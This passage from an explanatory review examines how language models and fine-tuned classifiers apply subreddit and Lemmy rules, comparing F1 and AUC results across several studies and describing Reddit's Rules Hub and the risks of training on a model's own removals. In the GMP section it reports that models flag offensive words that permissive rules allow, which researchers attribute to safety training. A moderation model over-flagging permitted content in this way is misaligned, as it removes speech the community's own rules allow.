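In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) directly tested the effect of adding rules, using the same collection of Reddit removals. They had ChatGPT classify 100 comments from each of 97 subreddits. Its average F1 was 0.56 with only the comment and 0.70 with the subreddit's name added, but 0.68 with the rules. BERT (2018), fine-tuned separately for each subreddit, scored 0.81.

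The rules helped in some communities, though the average doesn't show it. The table gives F1 for five subreddits that Kim and colleagues singled out because local training worked much better there.

| Subreddit | BERT, trained locally | ChatGPT with the name | ChatGPT with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/churning | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| r/conspiracy | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| r/DIY | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
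| r/fantasyfootball | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| r/Games | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

The rules improved all five scores, by as much as 16 points in r/fantasyfootball, but ChatGPT still scored lower than the local classifier in every case. Kim and colleagues say the average result was weak because most violations are insults, hate speech or spam, which ChatGPT already recognises, and because the official rules often omit the criteria behind the more specific removals.

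Part of the difference may also come from the wording of the prompts. When given the name, a model was asked whether moderators would delete the comment, and when given the rules, it was asked whether they prohibited the comment. The correct answer could be "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second. As in Zhan and colleagues' study, the rules came from Reddit's API and may have been years newer than the comments.

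To find the unwritten criteria, Kim and colleagues trained a model that can score short phrases as well as whole comments. During training, it splits each comment at random into a phrase and the remaining text. For "You asked a stupid question", the parts might be "stupid question" and "You asked a", with a marker for the gap. The model scores each part separately for removal and for keeping. If d₁ and d₂ are the differences between the two scores, the probability of removal is

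1 / (1 + exp(−(d₁ + d₂))).

Because the model can only add the two results, it has to learn how much each part contributes. Suppose d₁ is 1.5 and d₂ is 0.5. The whole comment then gets a probability of 0.88, and the phrase alone gets 0.82. With one such model per subreddit, researchers can compare how the same phrase scores in different communities.

In r/politics, "Russian" scored 0.96, compared with an average of 0.56, because users accused each other of being Russian spies. In r/fantasyfootball, "should I use" and "thinking about starting" scored high, probably because people used these phrases to ask about their own teams, which a written rule restricts. In r/Games, the names of games and companies scored high, and many of the removed comments that mentioned them criticised game companies. No written rule in the study clearly covers those removals.

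Moderators could read such a list and write down the criteria they want to keep. They would also find associations they don't want. When the researchers ran 60 of the classifiers on 50 harmless AI-written comments containing "mod", 16 classifiers flagged every comment. In 16% of subreddits, more than 90% of the comments in the dataset that mentioned "mod" had been removed. The dataset had equal numbers of removed and kept comments, so the real rates were lower. If moderators remove 5% of all comments, a rate of 90% in the balanced data corresponds to about 32% in the community, more than six times the overall removal rate.

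A model that follows written rules should hide a polite question to a moderator only if a rule forbids it, whereas a classifier trained on the moderation log may learn to hide all such questions.

### What members value

In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) studied what members like, another local standard that communities seldom write down. They collected up to 5,000 comments from each of 15 subreddits. Half had scores (upvotes minus downvotes) in the subreddit's top 5%, and half were below its 70th percentile. Models had to tell the two groups apart.

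GPT-4o (2024) had an AUC of 0.62 when given the subreddit's description and the preceding comment. Gemma 3 4B (2025), a far smaller model fine-tuned on the subreddits' own comments, reached 0.71 with the same context. ModernBERT, a newer version of BERT, reached 0.74 when trained separately on each subreddit and 0.73 when trained on all of them together. The small difference suggests much of what ModernBERT learnt was common to the 15 communities.

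Comparing GPT-4o with ModernBERT by AUC is unfair to GPT-4o, which answered only yes or no. For such answers, AUC is the average of recall and the share of low-scoring comments correctly rejected, so it does not reflect any ranking among comments that received the same answer. Gemma also gave a single answer, so its lead over GPT-4o is better evidence for local training than ModernBERT's.

Goyal and colleagues also report that general models given a basic prompt missed over 80% of the valued comments. But the prompt was to judge whether a comment was in the top 5%, while half of the test comments were, so a model that followed it literally would label too few comments as valued. The results show that general models can't reliably identify what a community likes from a basic prompt, but they are little evidence of how well a model can apply a written rule.

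### Picking the broken rule from a list

A model can also learn how moderators apply rules in other communities, and then use a new community's rules. Samory and colleagues built two versions of such a model, ModQ, both based on BERT. ModQ-Extract joins all the rules into one text and marks the part that contains the rule a comment broke, as a reading-comprehension system marks an answer in a passage. ModQ-Select scores the comment against each rule and picks the highest-scoring rule.

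ModQ-Extract's training shuffles and renumbers the rules and leaves out one at random, sometimes the one the comment broke. This discourages the model from memorising, for instance, that rule 3 is usually the answer in one community.

The Lemmy dataset contains 19,016 removed comments and 21,518 other comments from 413 communities. The rules came from each community's description at the time of the removal, which avoids judging old comments by new rules. GPT-4o (2024) extracted the rules from the descriptions and was correct about 87% of the time in a check of 100 sets. Four in five of the moderators' reasons cited a rule number. For the rest, a program looked for a rule with nearly the same meaning.

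ModQ-Select had an F1 of 0.87 on acceptable Lemmy comments and 0.86 on removed ones. An earlier classifier, which receives the community's name but not its rules, scored 0.85 and 0.83. The full list of rules seems to add only 0.02 to 0.03 to F1 in communities included in the models' training data, although ModQ also shows a moderator which rule to check.

The harder test used 20 communities and, separately, 20 rules that Samory and colleagues had left out of training. All the models did worse than they had on familiar communities and rules, but both versions of ModQ outperformed the earlier methods in nearly every category. This is the best evidence here for using rules in a community without labels.

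The test is still favourable to the model. The researchers counted a rule as new if that combination of rule and community was missing from the training data, so the model may have seen "be civil" many times in other communities. They also kept only removals for which the moderator had given a reason that matched a written rule. This excludes removals not covered by the written rules, which would count against the model in a real community.

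### When the rules change

In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) tested whether models change their decisions when the rules change. They applied four sets of rules to the same 2,000 English texts, and each set allowed anything it didn't prohibit. The rules for shopping reviews prohibited all insults, along with immoral behaviour and some kinds of hate. The rules for an esports chat prohibited insults about gender, hate based on sexual orientation or religion, and discrimination against disabled people. An ordinary insult therefore broke the shopping rules but not the esports rules.

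Of the more than 20 models tested, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 mini (all 2025) had the highest average F1 scores. DeepSeek-V3.1 (2025) averaged 0.60, or 0.65 when it reasoned step by step before answering. Adding two worked examples raised the average F1 of six models by 0.03, with most of the gain on one of the four sets.

GPT-4.1 (2025) had a precision of 0.72 under the shopping rules and 0.51 under the esports rules. Dong and colleagues think safety training makes models flag offensive words even when the rules permit them. That may well be part of the reason, but the esports rules also forbid fewer of the texts, which contain 591 general insults, forbidden only by the shopping rules, and 176 insults about gender. This difference would probably have lowered precision even if the model had applied both sets of rules equally well.

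The correct answers also came mostly from other models. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 labelled the texts, and people chose the label only when all three disagreed. The benchmark therefore measures whether models agree with each other on what a rule means, not whether they agree with the moderators who wrote it.

A newer model, Gemini 3.5 (2026), did fairly well with a written policy in the Bluesky study by Majumdar and colleagues. It passed most of the acceptable posts and caught about 59% of the violations, a figure inferred from the published results. But the researchers labeled the posts themselves, and moderators might have judged them differently. On Reddit, GPT-5 mini (2025) did poorly at predicting moderators' final decisions, even with the subreddit's rules.

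Stronger models will probably misread the rules less often, including permissive ones. But they can identify an unwritten criterion only if they can infer it from examples or from prior knowledge of the community.

### Reddit's Rules Hub

Reddit's Rules Hub already uses language models to check whether posts and comments go against the intent of a subreddit's rule, instead of matching patterns as AutoModerator does. *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (Horne, 2026) reports that Reddit tested the tool with moderators from more than 700 communities before making it available to newly created subreddits in August 2026.

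Moderators write the rules and choose which ones the tool enforces. For each rule, they decide whether a suspected violation goes to the moderation queue, is filtered or is removed automatically. They can read logs that explain the tool's actions, and they can try a rule on older posts before switching it on. If the trial misses comments they would remove because the rule is incomplete, they can add the missing criterion and try again.

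Trials on older posts are least useful to brand-new subreddits, which have few or no older posts. Yet these subreddits were the first to get Rules Hub in its wider release. Reddit says the tool isn't ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) reports that Rules Hub and two other tools will eventually take over AutoModerator's enforcement work, but only after tests with moderators.

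In September, Reddit extended the tool to communities that had no AutoModerator settings and to moderators who had recently signed up for early access. Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026) says improvements to the model also let the tool handle some written rules it couldn't support before.

These announcements give no accuracy figures. Social Media Today quotes Reddit's description of the tool's controls and warns that false positives may increase, but gives no error rate. Participation by 700 communities shows that many moderators were willing to try Rules Hub, but not how often they agreed with it.

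Outside researchers may find this hard to measure, because they would need access to Reddit's data to save comments before moderators remove them, as Ye and colleagues did. Reddit stopped accepting new requests for public API access on 31 October 2026 and plans to end the remaining access in March 2027. Apps and bots must move to Reddit's developer platform, so a similar study would depend on what Reddit allows there.

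### Learning from a model's own removals

A community that starts with little training data will soon have a large log of moderation decisions if it uses such a tool. When the tool removes a comment and no moderator reviews the removal, the label in that log records only the tool's decision. A classifier trained on such labels learns to imitate the tool, including its mistakes.

Suppose that a subreddit receives 10,000 comments, 500 of which break its rules. An automatic system removes 400 comments, of which 300 are violations and 100 are acceptable. Users appeal, and moderators restore 10 of the acceptable ones. The log now has 390 comments labelled "removed", and it treats the 200 missed violations as acceptable. The table compares the system with a perfect classifier, first by the truth and then by the log. (These numbers are invented.)

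| | True precision | True recall | Precision by the log | Recall by the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic system | 75% | 60% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Perfect classifier | 100% | 100% | 60% | 77% |

The system looks almost flawless because the log consists mainly of its own decisions. The perfect classifier looks much worse because it is marked wrong for catching the 200 missed violations and allowing the 90 acceptable comments that nobody restored. A team that used the log to choose between them would keep the less accurate system.

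Older logs have the same problem to some extent, since bots took many of the actions in them. But AutoModerator's patterns are easy to read, so a team can work out which labels came from a faulty word filter. A language model's mistakes are harder to trace, and they may change when the model changes.

Sending suspected violations to the moderation queue gives better labels, because a person makes the decision. These labels are still selective, and they may not be fully independent of the tool's judgment. A moderator who knows that the tool flagged a doubtful comment might remove it when they would otherwise have left it online. How often this happens on Reddit is unknown.

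A model can also influence the reasons moderators give for removals. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in March that Reddit was introducing AI-suggested removal reasons. If a moderator removes a comment and accepts the suggested reason, the log may contain a human decision with a reason that a model chose. Datasets such as NormVio and the Lemmy collection use moderators' stated reasons to identify the broken rule. A model like ModQ, if trained on newer reasons of this kind, would partly be learning another model's suggestions.

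A team can limit the damage by recording whether a person or a program made each decision, and by leaving unreviewed automatic removals out of both training and test data. It also needs a random sample of all new comments, including those the tool removed, which moderators judge without seeing the tool's output. To estimate how much that output influences moderators, the team can later have them judge some of these comments again with the output visible and others again without it.
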